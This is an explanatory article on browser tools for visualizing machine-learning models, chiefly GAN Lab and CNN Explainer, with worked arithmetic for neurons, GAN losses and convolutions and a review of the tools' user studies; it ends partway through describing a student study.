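# Browser-based tools for seeing how machine-learning models work: GAN Lab, CNN Explainer, the What-If Tool and their successors

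## What these tools show and whom they are for

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers fitted to data automatically, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Large models hold millions or billions of these numbers, and reading them would teach a person almost nothing about how the model works. Since about 2014, researchers and engineers have been building web pages where visitors can run a model, change something and watch the result while writing little or no code.

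GAN Lab and CNN Explainer teach how particular types of model work, while the What-If Tool is for people who already have a model to test. GAN Lab, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Google presented in 2018, lets visitors train a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which one makes fake data and the other learns to distinguish it from real data. CNN Explainer, a 2020 project led from Georgia Tech, shows how a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of model that slides small filters over an image, processes a photograph. Google's What-If Tool lets users edit data and see how their model's predictions change.

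### One neuron, then many

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers and outputs one. *Neural networks*, a lesson in Google's online machine-learning course, gives the formula for this output as σ(w · x + b). Here x is the list of inputs, w is a list of weights, one for each input, and b is the bias, another adjustable number. The activation function, σ, is a fixed curve that the neuron applies to the sum.

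Take a neuron with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = −0.4, weights of 0.5 and −1.0, and a bias of 0.2. Its weighted sum is

(0.5 × 0.6) + (−1.0 × −0.4) + 0.2 = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.9.

The neuron then applies an activation function to the sum. A popular one, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so the neuron outputs 0.9. Another, tanh, squeezes any sum into the range from −1 to 1 and would give about 0.72. If both inputs change sign, the sum falls to −0.5, so ReLU gives 0 and tanh gives about −0.46. The output is called the neuron's activation for that input. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

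Without the curve, extra layers would be pointless. If one layer computes wx + b, and the next multiplies the result by v and adds c, the two together compute (vw)x + (vb + c), which a single layer could compute. With a curve between the layers, the network can draw boundaries that aren't straight.

Training is the search for weights that give a low loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. The usual method is gradient descent, which Google's *Linear regression*, from the same course, describes as a loop. The weights start at random values near zero. Each pass calculates the loss, finds the direction in which each weight should move to lower it, and moves each weight a little that way. The loop repeats until the loss stops falling.

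One turn of the loop is easy to do by hand. Suppose the ReLU neuron above should have output 1, and the loss is the squared error, (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The slope of the loss is −0.12 for the first weight, 0.08 for the second and −0.2 for the bias. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, the weights move to 0.512 and −1.008 and the bias to 0.22. The neuron now outputs about 0.93, and the loss has dropped by about half. In a network with several layers, backpropagation computes the slopes for all the weights, working backwards from the output.

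With a sensible step size, this loop always reaches the best available weights for a linear model. It may not do so for a network with several layers, where the result depends heavily on the hyperparameters, the settings that people choose, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Running the trained model on an input with its weights fixed is called inference.

### Learners, practitioners and researchers

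*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of visual tools for neural networks, sorts the users of such tools by how much they know into model developers, model users with some technical background, and non-experts. The survey notes that these groups overlap, and a developer may well open a beginners' page to sharpen an intuition. Its "developers" also include both engineers who have to get a model working and scientists who want to know what goes on inside it, and the two need quite different things on the screen. The question a user brings is a better guide to the tool they need than how much they know.

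A learner wants to know how this kind of model works, so any example small enough to follow will do, even if the network is useless for real work.

Practitioners want to understand how their own models behave. Someone who has built a model to score loan applications gains little from a toy network. They want to know whether the score would change if the applicant earned slightly more, or whether the model makes more mistakes with women than with men.

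Researchers want to know which parts of a model compute a given output, so they need access to that model's activations and weights. Hohman and colleagues describe an early tool for this, LSTMVis, which is for networks that read sequences such as text. The user selects a stretch of the input, looks at which internal values change there, then searches a large data set for places where the same values change similarly.

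The same person can ask all of these questions in a week. But a page that works well for one question may not help with the others, and it is unfair to criticize a page for beginners because it can't be used to debug a bank's model.

### From ConvNetJS to TensorFlow Playground

The idea of training a network on a web page owes much to ConvNetJS, a JavaScript library by Andrej Karpathy, then a PhD student at Stanford. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the library's public code to 5 January 2014. "Open a tab and you're training," Karpathy wrote on the home page. In *Next Generation Machine Learning*, an interview with Data Science Weekly, he said beginners previously had to install and compile a lot of software and then, if it ran at all, watch a console window repeatedly print the average loss, an experience he called "dreadful". He had expected image networks to be too slow in a browser,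 but quick tests in Chrome changed his mind. The ConvNetJS demo for handwritten digits reaches about 99% accuracy within a few minutes.

Karpathy already had in mind the kind of learning that later tools aim for. He argued that a person who moves a slider for the learning rate and immediately sees what happens to the accuracy quickly builds an intuition for it. His own demos, which needed no installation, only partly offered this. The ConvNetJS demo for two-dimensional data trains a small network on red and green points and repeatedly paints its predictions underneath them during training. To change the network, however, the visitor has to edit a few lines of JavaScript in a text box and press a button to reload it.

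TensorFlow Playground also removed the need to write code. Daniel Smilkov and Shan Carter built it at Google, and by July 2016 Sato was recommending it, in *Understanding neural networks with TensorFlow Playground* (2016), to people who had also felt overwhelmed by textbook formulas. Smilkov, Carter and colleagues explained the tool's design and the reasons for it in *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017). Most later teaching tools follow the Playground's pattern in some way.

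Orange and blue dots lie scattered over a square, each with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the network has to predict the colour at every position. In a second mode, it predicts a number instead. The visitor picks one of four artificial data sets, which range from two well-separated clumps to a pair of interleaved spirals, and can add noise. Visitors can also change the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the activation function, the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples go into each update) and the regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. They can feed in simple combinations such as x₁² or x₁x₂ beside the raw coordinates, then press play to start training.

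The page redraws nearly everything as the network trains. Lines join the neurons, and each line's thickness shows the size of a weight. On the live page, TensorFlow's *Tinker With a Neural Network Right Here in Your Browser*, lines are blue for positive weights and orange for negative ones. A large coloured square at the right shows the network's current prediction for every position. Curves track the loss on the training data and on separate test data, so a visitor can notice when the network has only memorised its examples.

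Smilkov and colleagues single out one addition, a small picture inside every neuron that shows its output for all possible values of x₁ and x₂ at once. The worked neuron from earlier would appear as a square with a straight edge across it, because its weighted sum is zero exactly along the line 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.2 = 0. Neurons in the next layer combine several such edges into corners and bumps, and the output combines those again, so visitors can see the shape being built from left to right. They can also take a shortcut by using x₁² and x₂² as inputs. A single neuron can then separate a disc of blue dots from the orange ring around it, because a weighted sum of the two squares measures distance from the centre.

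Failures are just as easy to see. Smilkov and colleagues set the learning rate to the maximum and show the resulting network, which never learned to classify its data and has thick lines and harsh, high-contrast pictures throughout. In another example, several neurons in the first hidden layer have already nearly solved the problem, so the later layers are redundant.

Smilkov and colleagues gave two main reasons for building an interactive tool instead of offering a programming exercise. First, students struggle to turn a network's equations into a mental picture of what it does to space. Second, many decisions in real projects, such as how many layers to use, rest on experience as much as on theory, and people normally get that experience by coding and training one system after another. Direct manipulation is meant to help them get it faster. The term comes from user-interface research and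 describes controls whose effects are "rapid, incremental and reversible". Reversibility makes people willing to try things, which is why the page's tagline reads "You can't break it. We promise." Smilkov and colleagues thought the approach would save time even for people who can program.

They also designed the tool with teachers in mind. The web address changes with every setting, so a teacher can save a particular network as a link, hide the controls that a lesson does not need, and lead a class through a series of such links. They report that audiences laughed and gasped when a network had trouble with the spirals, and that Reddit users competed to solve them. This is good evidence that people enjoyed the tool, but the designers did not measure what anybody learned.

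Despite its name, the Playground does not use TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Its makers wrote their own tiny library so that everything would run in the browser. Google's *About TensorFlow Playground* describes the Playground as an open-source project that Google does not support as a product.

Interactive articles developed alongside the playgrounds. In them, an author leads the reader through an argument with figures the reader can manipulate. Chris Olah's illustrated essays on neural networks were an early example, and Smilkov and colleagues name them, with Karpathy's work, as an inspiration. The journal *Distill* published such articles, and at its launch Nielsen (2017) hoped for ones whose users would "work directly with machine learning models". When the editors paused the journal in July 2021, they attributed the shortage of such articles mainly to the effort they take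 and the rare mix of scientific and design skill they require (Distill, 2021). Volunteer editors had spent more than 50 hours on some of the early ones.

### Three tools and their design views

Each of these three tools has a paper by its makers: *GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and colleagues, 2018), *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) and *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019).

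| | GAN Lab | CNN Explainer | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Learners | Learners | Practitioners |
| Model | A small GAN that produces points on a plane | A small trained CNN that sorts images into ten classes | The user's own trained model |
| What the user changes | Shape of the real data, network size, learning rates, pace of training | Input image, part of the network to inspect | Values in a data point, decision thresholds |
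| What the page shows | Real and fake points, both networks' current state, loss curves | Activations in every layer, with the arithmetic behind them | Predictions, similar cases with a different result, error rates by group |
| Where the model runs | In the browser, training included | In the browser, inference only | Usually outside the page, on a model server or in a notebook |

Kahng and colleagues stayed closest to the Playground and borrowed its coloured square to display one of their two networks. They deliberately kept to two-dimensional data. Real GANs mostly produce images, which have far too many dimensions to plot, and the usual techniques for reducing the number of dimensions would have given beginners one more thing to understand. They wanted people to see how two networks affect each other during training, and moving dots can show that.

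Wang and colleagues objected that the Playground does not explain the underlying mathematical operations, and that lessons from artificial dots may be hard to apply to realistic data. Instructors and former students had told them that beginners struggle to connect the arithmetic of a single layer with the structure of the whole network. CNN Explainer therefore uses real photographs and lets learners click from an overview down to the individual multiplications. It shows only a network that has already been trained, because training one in the browser would have required large downloads and been slow.

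Wexler and colleagues built the What-If Tool for testing a user's own model, not for explaining a type of model. They first hoped to reach journalists, activists and civil-society groups, but narrowed the audience to people with some machine-learning experience because the tool requires a trained model and a data set. In usability studies, these people wanted to test many ideas with very little code. The tool does not show a model's internals, both because that would require code written for each model and because practitioners sometimes have no access to them.

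The What-If Tool shows how a model's outputs relate to its inputs, but not how the model computes them. Because it uses only inputs and outputs, the same screens can compare a neural network with a simple linear model. A practitioner can find out how much a higher income raises a loan score, for example, but not which weights or activations produced the rise.

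## Training a model in front of the learner: GAN Lab

GAN Lab is the only one of the three tools in which users train the model themselves. Kahng and colleagues justify this by arguing that GANs are hard to learn because students must understand both what each of the two networks does and how its training depends on the current state of the other. The networks' effects on each other build up over thousands of small updates, and even experts sometimes struggle to follow them. The usual textbook diagram of boxes and arrows shows which network feeds which, but not how the fake data drifts towards the real data, overshoots and comes back.

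A video could show this too, but only for the settings its maker filmed. On a live page, a learner who wonders what would happen if one network got three updates for every update of the other can change the setting and watch. Kahng and colleagues took the idea partly from older tools for teaching algorithms, which let students run a program one step at a time, and partly from "explorable explanations", Bret Victor's name for explanations that readers learn from by playing with examples. They expected practice with the tool to be useful even to engineers who already train GANs.

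GAN Lab does all its training in the visitor's browser, using Google's TensorFlow.js library, because each visitor needs a separate model and training even a few at once can slow down a powerful server.

### How the two networks train each other

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In GAN Lab the forgeries are points on a plane, and one round of training goes like this:

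1. The program draws a batch of random points, the noise.
2. The generator moves each noise point, z, to a new position, G(z). The results are the fake points.
3. The discriminator gives every point, real or fake, a score D between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the point is real.
4. The discriminator's weights take a small step that raises the scores of real points and lowers those of fake ones. The generator stays fixed.
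5. The generator makes new fakes and the discriminator scores them. Now the generator's weights take a small step that raises those scores, while the discriminator stays fixed.

The generator never receives a real point. It learns about the real data only through the discriminator, since backpropagation computes the direction each fake point would have to move to score higher.

For one real point x and one fake point G(z), the discriminator's loss is

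L_D = −log D(x) − log(1 − D(G(z))),

with natural logarithms. In training, the program averages this over the batch. Suppose the discriminator gives the real point 0.9 and the fake one 0.2. The first term is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and the second is −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22, so the loss is about 0.33. A discriminator that can only guess gives both points 0.5, and its loss is 2 × 0.69, or about 1.39.

In the original version of the game, the generator minimises log(1 − D(G(z))), the only part of the formula that depends on it. The two networks therefore push the same quantity in opposite directions. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed a practical difficulty with this. Early fakes are so poor that their scores are close to zero, and the curve is almost flat there. If a fake's score doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, the loss falls by only about 0.01. They suggested that the generator minimise

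L_G = −log D(G(z))

instead, which falls by 0.69 for the same improvement. In the example above, the generator's loss would be −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61, and it would drop to 0.69 once the fake scored 0.5. The replacement is a heuristic with no theoretical motivation, according to *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), and it can make the gradients unstable.

For the single neuron in the earlier example, a rising loss would have meant trouble. In a GAN, the discriminator's loss may climb from 0.33 towards 1.39 because the fakes have become hard to distinguish from real points, which is the purpose of the training. Goodfellow and colleagues made this exact. If the real data have density p_data(x) at some position and the fakes have density p_g(x), the best possible discriminator gives that position the score

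D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

The score is 0.75 where real points are three times as dense as fake ones, and 0.5 where the densities match. The loss of this best discriminator is log 4 − 2 × JSD, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and log 2 ≈ 0.69 if they don't overlap at all. The loss therefore rises from 0 to 1.39 as the fake distribution goes from not overlapping the real one to matching it exactly.

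This only holds for the best discriminator. One that has learned nothing and scores everything 0.5 also has a loss of 1.39, however bad the fakes are. A learner who watches only the loss curve can't tell whether the generator has succeeded or the discriminator has learned nothing, and has to look at the points too.

### What the screen shows

The model overview graph, on the left, is a live version of the textbook diagram. The two networks are large boxes, and six smaller boxes hold data such as the noise, the fake points and the discriminator's predictions. Data flow from left to right, and a large backward loop for each network represents backpropagation. Each box contains a small picture of its current contents. Real data are green and fake data purple, because Kahng and colleagues thought the more traditional red would suggest that fake data are bad.

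The layered distributions view, in the middle, enlarges these pictures and overlays them. Visitors can switch each layer on or off. The simplest useful combination is the fake points over contour lines that mark where the real points are dense, which shows how well the fake points match the real ones.

The discriminator's heat map, another layer, is the counterpart of the Playground's coloured square. It colours every position by the score the discriminator gives it, from dark green (probably real) to dark purple (probably fake). When the discriminator is doing well, green dots lie on green areas and purple dots on purple areas. As training approaches the optimum, the map fades to grey, which represents a score of 0.5. A grey map means the GAN has succeeded if the two sets of points overlap, but if they are far apart, the discriminator has failed.

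Pink lines show the generator's gradients. Each line starts at a fake point and runs in the direction that would lower the generator's loss, and a longer line means a larger gradient. The lines point towards green areas, which may or may not contain the real points.

The warped grid is the hardest layer to read. It starts as a square grid laid over the noise. The generator moves every corner of every cell to a new position, so the grid stretches, folds and twists. If the noise is uniform, every cell holds the same share of it, so a cell that shrinks ends up with densely packed fakes, and GAN Lab draws it more opaquely. To produce a ring, the generator has to bend the whole square into one, and hovering over the generator shows an animation of this.

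Line charts on the right show both losses and two measures of how far apart the real and fake points are, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the related Kullback–Leibler divergence. GAN Lab calculates the divergences by dividing the plane into cells and comparing the share of real and fake points in each. Because this calculation doesn't involve the discriminator, it is a useful check on the loss curves.

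### Slowing down and changing the settings

Visitors can let training run, advance it one round at a time, or update only one of the networks. A slow-motion mode breaks each network's turn into five steps: run the generator, run the discriminator, compute the loss, compute the gradients, and update the weights. At each step, it highlights the relevant part of the graph for a few seconds and adds a short text.

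Kahng and colleagues illustrate these controls with two invented people. Alice, a data scientist new to GANs, repeatedly presses the button that updates only the generator. The fake points move towards the real ones and then past them, because they are following green areas on a map that stays fixed. When she updates only the discriminator, the points stay still and the colours behind them shift until the boundary is in the right place again. When she alternates between the two buttons, the fake points settle onto the real data.

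For each network, visitors can set the number of layers and neurons, the learning rate, the method for updating the weights, and the number of updates per round. They can also choose between loss functions and between types of noise. Most changes to these hyperparameters take effect during training, but some, such as changes to the number of layers, do not. Visitors can use one of five ready-made data sets or paint their own with a brush.

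Bob, the other invented user, is a machine-learning engineer whose fake points keep swinging back and forth around the real ones. He guesses that a learning rate is too high and lowers the discriminator's, which makes the swinging worse. He restores that rate and lowers the generator's, and the swinging dies down. Next he gives the discriminator three updates for each generator update. Training speeds up because a better discriminator gives the generator stronger gradients.

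### Producing and recognising mode collapse

Many data sets have several dense regions, or modes. Mode collapse is a failure in which the generator covers only some of them, or even only one point. To produce it in GAN Lab, Bob picks a data set with three separate clumps, adds layers to both networks and presses play. After a few seconds, the fake points seem to have vanished. He hides the real points and finds all the fakes piled on a single spot. When he tries other settings, he sees mode collapse more often with larger networks.

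A less extreme case is easier to miss. Suppose the real points are split equally among three clumps, and the fakes reproduce one clump perfectly but are absent from the other two. Every fake point sits among real ones, so the picture may look like a success. But fakes are three times as dense as real points in the clump they reproduce, so the best discriminator scores it 0.25 and the other two 1. The heat map is purple over the reproduced clump and green over the others. The discriminator's loss is 0.75, well below 1.39, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at about 0.32 instead of falling to zero.

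The generator's loss does not reward variety. The discriminator scores each point separately, so a generator that repeats one high-scoring point does as well as one that produces many different ones. Goodfellow and colleagues called this danger "the Helvetica scenario" in the first GAN paper and warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator. The generator-only button lets a visitor create that imbalance.

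*Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) presents Goodfellow's 2016 explanation, which is based on the order in which the two networks move. If the discriminator always reached its best response before the generator moved, the generator could win only by matching the whole distribution. If the generator instead finds its best response to a fixed discriminator, it should send all the noise to whichever position has the highest score. Ordinary training alternates between small steps for each network and doesn't favour the first order over the second. The paper also shows a GAN learning a ring of clumps on a plane one clump at a time, with the generator moving to another clump whenever the discriminator learns to reject the current one.

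### Points instead of pictures

Almost everything GAN Lab shows depends on the data being two-dimensional. The heat map, the warped grid and the pink lines all need a plane on which every possible data point has a place. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels would need 784 dimensions.

Another browser tool, GAN Playground, instead trains GANs on small images of handwritten digits, clothes and everyday objects, and lets visitors build both networks layer by layer. The pictures may improve, but the page warns that the network is "more likely" to get stuck in failures such as mode collapse. This is closer to real use and satisfying when it works, but blurry digits don't show why the generator changed the way it did.

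Kahng and colleagues are confident that the general process also applies to images, including when each network updates, how data flow between the networks and how the losses drive the changes. They are less sure about particular behaviours, because larger networks interact in more complicated ways. They called it an open research problem whether mode collapse and other effects that visitors see in two dimensions would appear similarly in high dimensions.

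Bob's discovery about the discriminator may not apply to image GANs. In two dimensions, real and fake points usually overlap somewhere. In the huge space of possible images they may not overlap at all, and then a discriminator can separate them without giving the generator any useful signal. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem. A visitor who learned from GAN Lab that a stronger discriminator speeds up training could find that it stops an image GAN from learning. GAN Lab also makes training look quick, although image GANs are notoriously slow and unstable to train.

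### How the makers designed and evaluated it

Kahng and colleagues spent 11 months designing GAN Lab. An early version had all the controls needed to train a GAN but no overview graph, only a long list of hyperparameters. Pilot users, including machine-learning experts, found it hard to use because they had to remember which setting belonged to which part of the model. The team added the graph and moved each control next to the part it affects. Many people also couldn't tell at first that the warped grid had started as a square, but the animation made this clear to all of them.

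These trials are decent evidence that the screen became easier to read. The designers wrote the stories of Alice and Bob to illustrate what the tool can do, so the stories are not evidence about learning. The 2018 paper does not test what anyone learned and leaves that to future studies.

GAN Lab went online in September 2018, and more than 70,000 people from over 160 countries tried it within a year. By July 2020 the total had passed 130,000. *How Does Visualization Help People Learn Deep Learning?* (Kahng and Chau, 2020) reports these figures and two studies, one conducted with six people over video calls and one that analyzed visitors' clicks.

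Five of the six participants were PhD students who had taken a course in deep learning, and the sixth was an undergraduate with research experience. They got a five-minute overview of GANs and a five-minute tutorial, explored freely while thinking aloud, and then rated the tool from 1 to 7, with 7 the most favourable. The average rating was 6.5 for how well it helped them understand what a GAN consists of, 6.2 for the effects of hyperparameters, and 5.5, the lowest, for what the generator does. Several liked changing settings during training, and one tried to reproduce mode collapse after reading about it. Those who knew less about GANs were sometimes unsure what to try.

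Over 20 weeks in 2019, Kahng and Chau also recorded the clicks of 6,828 visitors, leaving out Europeans and anyone who never clicked. They analysed only the 1,239 visitors (about 18%) who clicked at least 25 times.

| What the active visitors did at least once | Share of the 1,239 |
|---|---|
| Trained on another ready-made data set | 88% |
| Watched the animation of the warped grid | 61% |
| Drew their own data and trained on it | 56% |
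| Changed a hyperparameter during training | 27% |
| Used slow motion | 26% |
| Trained one network with the other frozen | 22% |

Kahng and Chau fairly conclude that many visitors used a variety of features without guidance, but the figures give less support to the original argument. The controls that best show how the two networks affect each other were used least, and only about a quarter of the keenest visitors tried them. Most people changed the data and watched. Kahng and Chau suggest that novices are more familiar with data than with hyperparameters, and that beginners might need set exercises. They also noticed visitors leaving while larger models were still training.

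Neither study measured understanding. The six participants already knew the basics and rated their own learning, and no comparison group spent the same 50 minutes reading a good textbook chapter. The clicks show that people were engaged, but they may still have misunderstood GANs. Kahng and Chau acknowledge this limitation and explain why understanding is hard to test. A teacher can check whether a student understands a sorting algorithm by asking what its next step will be, but that question rarely has a single right answer for a model that trains on random numbers. One of their proposals is to test whether learners can go on to build a working GAN.

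### What GANs are for now

GAN Lab's page, *Play with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) in your browser!*, still presents GANs as a recent invention and an especially effective way to generate images. That was true in 2018, but diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, have since become the dominant method. Mao and colleagues attribute diffusion models' success partly to stable training and to broad coverage of the data, which avoids severe mode collapse.

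Diffusion models are slower than GANs. The original version needed 1,000 steps to produce an image, and standard methods still need tens, while a GAN's generator needs one. Developers therefore use GAN training to make diffusion models faster. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) starts with a large trained diffusion model and trains it further against a discriminator until it can produce an image in a single step. On a standard measure of image quality, these images score better than those the original models produce in many steps. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) applies a similar method to sound. Some specialised fields still use GANs on their own. *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) uses them to generate pictures of skin cancer, a field where researchers have tested diffusion models less thoroughly.

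Some of the training problems that GAN Lab's visitors can produce with two-dimensional data still occur at this scale. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the discriminator's scores for real and generated images stayed large and almost constant while the generated images got worse. They concluded that the generator and the discriminator had adapted too closely to each other, and fixed the problem by regularly changing a random transformation of the image features that the discriminator receives.

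## Following an image through a trained network: CNN Explainer

CNN Explainer uses a trained network whose weights stay fixed, whereas GAN Lab's display keeps changing as training updates both of its networks. The learner picks a photograph, the network classifies it, and the learner can inspect every number computed along the way for as long as they like.

Wang and colleagues show the network at several levels of detail because earlier tools mostly explained either the arithmetic of a layer or the structure of the whole network. Karpathy's interactive demo concentrates on the arithmetic, while Adam Harley's 3D drawing of a digit-recognition network displays the layers and their connections. A student can follow the arithmetic without realising that the network still has to add the result to several others, or may be able to draw the whole diagram without knowing what calculation an arrow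 represents.

### What instructors and former students found hard

Before designing the tool, Wang and colleagues interviewed four university instructors for about half an hour each. Three taught deep learning and one taught computer vision. They then surveyed people who had studied CNNs about what had been hardest and what a visual tool should offer. Of the 43 people who replied, 19 met the criteria: ten PhD students, three master's students, five undergraduates and one faculty member.

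One difficulty was the structure of a CNN, in which some neurons take input from every neuron in the previous layer and others from only one. An instructor reported that students with little background find these connections very hard to follow. Survey respondents most wanted a tool to show the network's structure. The first design goal was therefore a single view of all the layers, their outputs and their connections.

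Another instructor thought the mathematics was the hardest part, and many of the former students agreed. The second goal was therefore to let learners explore the formulas with the mouse. Both groups had also found it hard to connect the formulas to the network's structure, so the third goal was a smooth transition between the two.

The last two goals owe more to earlier research and to practical concerns. Studies of algorithm animations in computer science teaching had produced mixed results, but evidence was growing that animations help when students do more than watch. So Wang and colleagues decided to add written explanations and to let learners change what they were looking at. They also wanted the tool to run as a web page, without a powerful server.

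The survey is weak evidence for a general claim about beginners. More than half of the respondents were PhD students, and all of them had already studied the subject, so the survey left out people who had given up on it. The answer options came from the instructor interviews. Respondents could write in their own answers, but some of the agreement between students and instructors may come from the wording of the form.

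### The arithmetic of one layer

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, over a picture. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the nine products. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and the filter lies over a patch with a bright strip down its right side:

| Patch of the picture | Filter |
|---|---|
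| 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | −1, 0, 1 |

The top row gives (−1 × 0.2) + (0 × 0.3) + (1 × 0.9) = 0.7. The other two rows also give 0.7, so the total is 2.1. The same filter gives 0 on an evenly lit patch and −2.1 when the bright strip is on the left. It therefore detects vertical edges, and the sign of its output shows whether the patch goes from dark to bright or from bright to dark, reading left to right. The weights here are invented for the example.

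A colour picture consists of three grids of pixels, for red, green and blue, and each needs its own 3×3 grid of weights. If the three weighted sums are 2.1, 0.6 and −0.4, and the bias is 0.1, the output at this position is 2.4. This is the same calculation as in the two-input neuron, but with 27 inputs. As the filter slides across the picture, its outputs fill a new grid, the activation map. CNN Explainer uses "neuron" for the whole map rather than a single number in it, which can confuse readers coming from TensorFlow Playground.

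The next two steps have no weights to learn. The map first goes through ReLU, as in the earlier example, and the 2.4 stays as it is. Max-pooling then divides the map into 2×2 blocks and keeps only the largest number from each, so a block containing 2.4, 0, 0.7 and 1.1 becomes 2.4.

After the last pooling layer, the network flattens its maps, which means that it reads them off row by row into one long list. Each class has its own weight for every number in the list. The weighted sum, plus a bias, is the class's raw score, or logit. Softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into scores between 0 and 1:

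pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀)).

With only three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores always add up to 1, even if the picture belongs to none of the classes.

### From 64 pixels a side to ten scores

CNN Explainer uses a network called Tiny VGG, a much shallower version of the well-known image classifier VGGNet. It has four convolutional layers, each with ten neurons and followed by a ReLU, and a max-pooling layer after every second convolution. A 3×3 filter must stay inside its input, so it fits in only 62 positions along a row of 64 pixels. Each convolution therefore reduces the height and width by two pixels, and each pooling layer halves both.

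| Layer | Size of its output | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| Input picture | 64 × 64 × 3 | 0 |
| First convolution and ReLU | 62 × 62 × 10 | 280 |
| Second convolution and ReLU | 60 × 60 × 10 | 910 |
| First max-pooling | 30 × 30 × 10 | 0 |
| Third convolution and ReLU | 28 × 28 × 10 | 910 |
| Fourth convolution and ReLU | 26 × 26 × 10 | 910 |
| Second max-pooling | 13 × 13 × 10 | 0 |
| Flattening | 1,690 | 0 |
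| Output | 10 | 16,910 |

Each of the ten neurons in the first layer has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights and one bias, which makes 280 numbers for the layer. In the later convolutional layers, each neuron takes in ten maps instead of three colours, so it has 90 weights and a bias. The output layer has 1,690 weights and a bias for each of the ten classes. The whole network has 19,870 weights and 50 biases, and about 85% of these 19,920 numbers are in the output layer.

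The convolutional layers have so few weights because each filter uses the same weights at every position. If the first layer had a separate weight connecting each input value to each value in its ten maps, it would need about 472 million weights.

Wang and colleagues chose ten everyday classes from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small colour photographs, and trained Tiny VGG on them. The classes are lifeboat, ladybug, pizza, bell pepper, school bus, koala, espresso, red panda, orange and sports car. The network classifies 70.8% of held-out pictures correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing, but a visitor who tries a dozen pictures will probably see several mistakes.

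### Three linked views

Suppose the learner chooses the photograph of a coffee cup. The overview, which is the opening screen, shows the whole network from left to right: the three colour channels, a hundred small activation maps in columns of ten, and the ten classes. Blue stands for positive numbers, red for negative ones and white for zero. When the learner hovers over a map, lines connect it to the maps that feed into it. These lines show that a convolutional neuron takes input from every map in the previous layer, while a ReLU or pooling neuron takes input from only one.

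Clicking a neuron in the first convolutional layer opens an elastic explanation view. The layers move apart and the distant ones fade, but the neighbouring ones stay visible so that the learner keeps their place. Small filters slide over the red, green and blue versions of the cup, each filling in an intermediate picture as it moves. Lines lead from these three pictures to the neuron's finished map, with the bias added on the way. The lines are moving dashes during the calculation and become solid when it ends.

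Another click opens the interactive formula view, which enlarges one of the sliding filters. The learner can move the 3×3 window over the input or the output, and the page fills in the multiplication with the pixel values and weights at that spot. This is the same sum worked out above, but with numbers from the cup image and the trained network.

ReLU and pooling neurons each have only one input map, so clicking them leads directly to the formula. *CNN 101* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), which presents an earlier prototype, describes a hypothetical biology researcher who has forgotten what ReLU does. He notices that all the red disappears from the maps after a ReLU layer, sees the same thing with other pictures, and guesses that the layer discards negative values. He then opens the formula, max(0, x), which confirms his guess. The scenario explains the design well because it shows how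 a learner can form a guess from the overview and check it against the formula one click away.

The learner then clicks "espresso" on the right to open another elastic view. It shows the flattened list as a column of short lines, each in the colour of the pixel it came from. Hovering over a pixel highlights its path through the list to the class. Many tutorials leave the flattening step out of their diagrams, which can leave students puzzled about how a stack of 13×13 grids turns into ten numbers. From this view the learner can open the softmax formula, in which each logit is an orange circle linked to its number in the equation.

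The page shows the formulas last because Wang and colleagues wanted learners to have a rough mental picture of the network before they met any mathematics. Short on-screen notes explain what the animations represent, and an article below the network covers each type of layer in more detail.

The article also contains a small separate widget for trying out a filter's size, its stride (how many pixels it moves at a time) and its padding (a border of extra pixels around the input). The number of positions along a row is

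(input + 2 × padding − filter) / stride + 1,

which for Tiny VGG's first layer is (64 + 0 − 3) / 1 + 1 = 62. Some combinations don't work. A filter of size 3 with a stride of 2 would have 2.5 positions on a row of six pixels.

Visitors can also upload their own pictures, which the page shrinks and crops to 64×64 pixels. This feature came out of research on animated algorithms. A widely used scale in that field ranks six degrees of engagement, from no viewing to presenting an algorithm to others, and changing the input is the fourth.

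### Sixteen students try it

To find out how beginners would use the finished tool, Wang and colleagues recruited 16 students who wanted to learn about CNNs (seven PhD students, seven master's students and two undergraduates). The students rated their own knowledge of CNNs at 2.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5. In a video call of about 50 minutes, a researcher gave each student a five-minute overview of CNNs and a three-minute tutorial on the tool. The student then explored the tool with a checklist of features, thinking aloud and asking questions when necessary. A questionnaire and an interview followed.

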